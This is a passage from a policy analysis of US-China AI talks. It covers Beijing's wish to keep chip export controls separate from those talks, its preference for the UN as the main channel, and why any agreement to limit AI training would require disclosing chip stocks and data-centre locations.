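Beijing instead tries to keep chip exports separate from the AI talks, or to deal with both on its own terms. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for the AI talks. He Weiwen, a former Chinese trade official, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the friction its new rule had caused. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China has more support at the UN from developing countries that resent the chip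 restrictions.

The two sides can keep chips out of talks about accidents, but not out of talks about limiting training, which would have to cover how many chips each country has, where they are and who may buy more. The suspicion of containment would matter most in those talks, because Beijing would be giving a rival a list of its data centres while that rival was still trying to restrict China's supply of chips.

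American negotiators could reduce the suspicion by accepting inspections of American data centres on the same terms and by saying which controls they would lift if China complied. Congress would have to agree to both, and in early December it was preparing to add three more restrictions.
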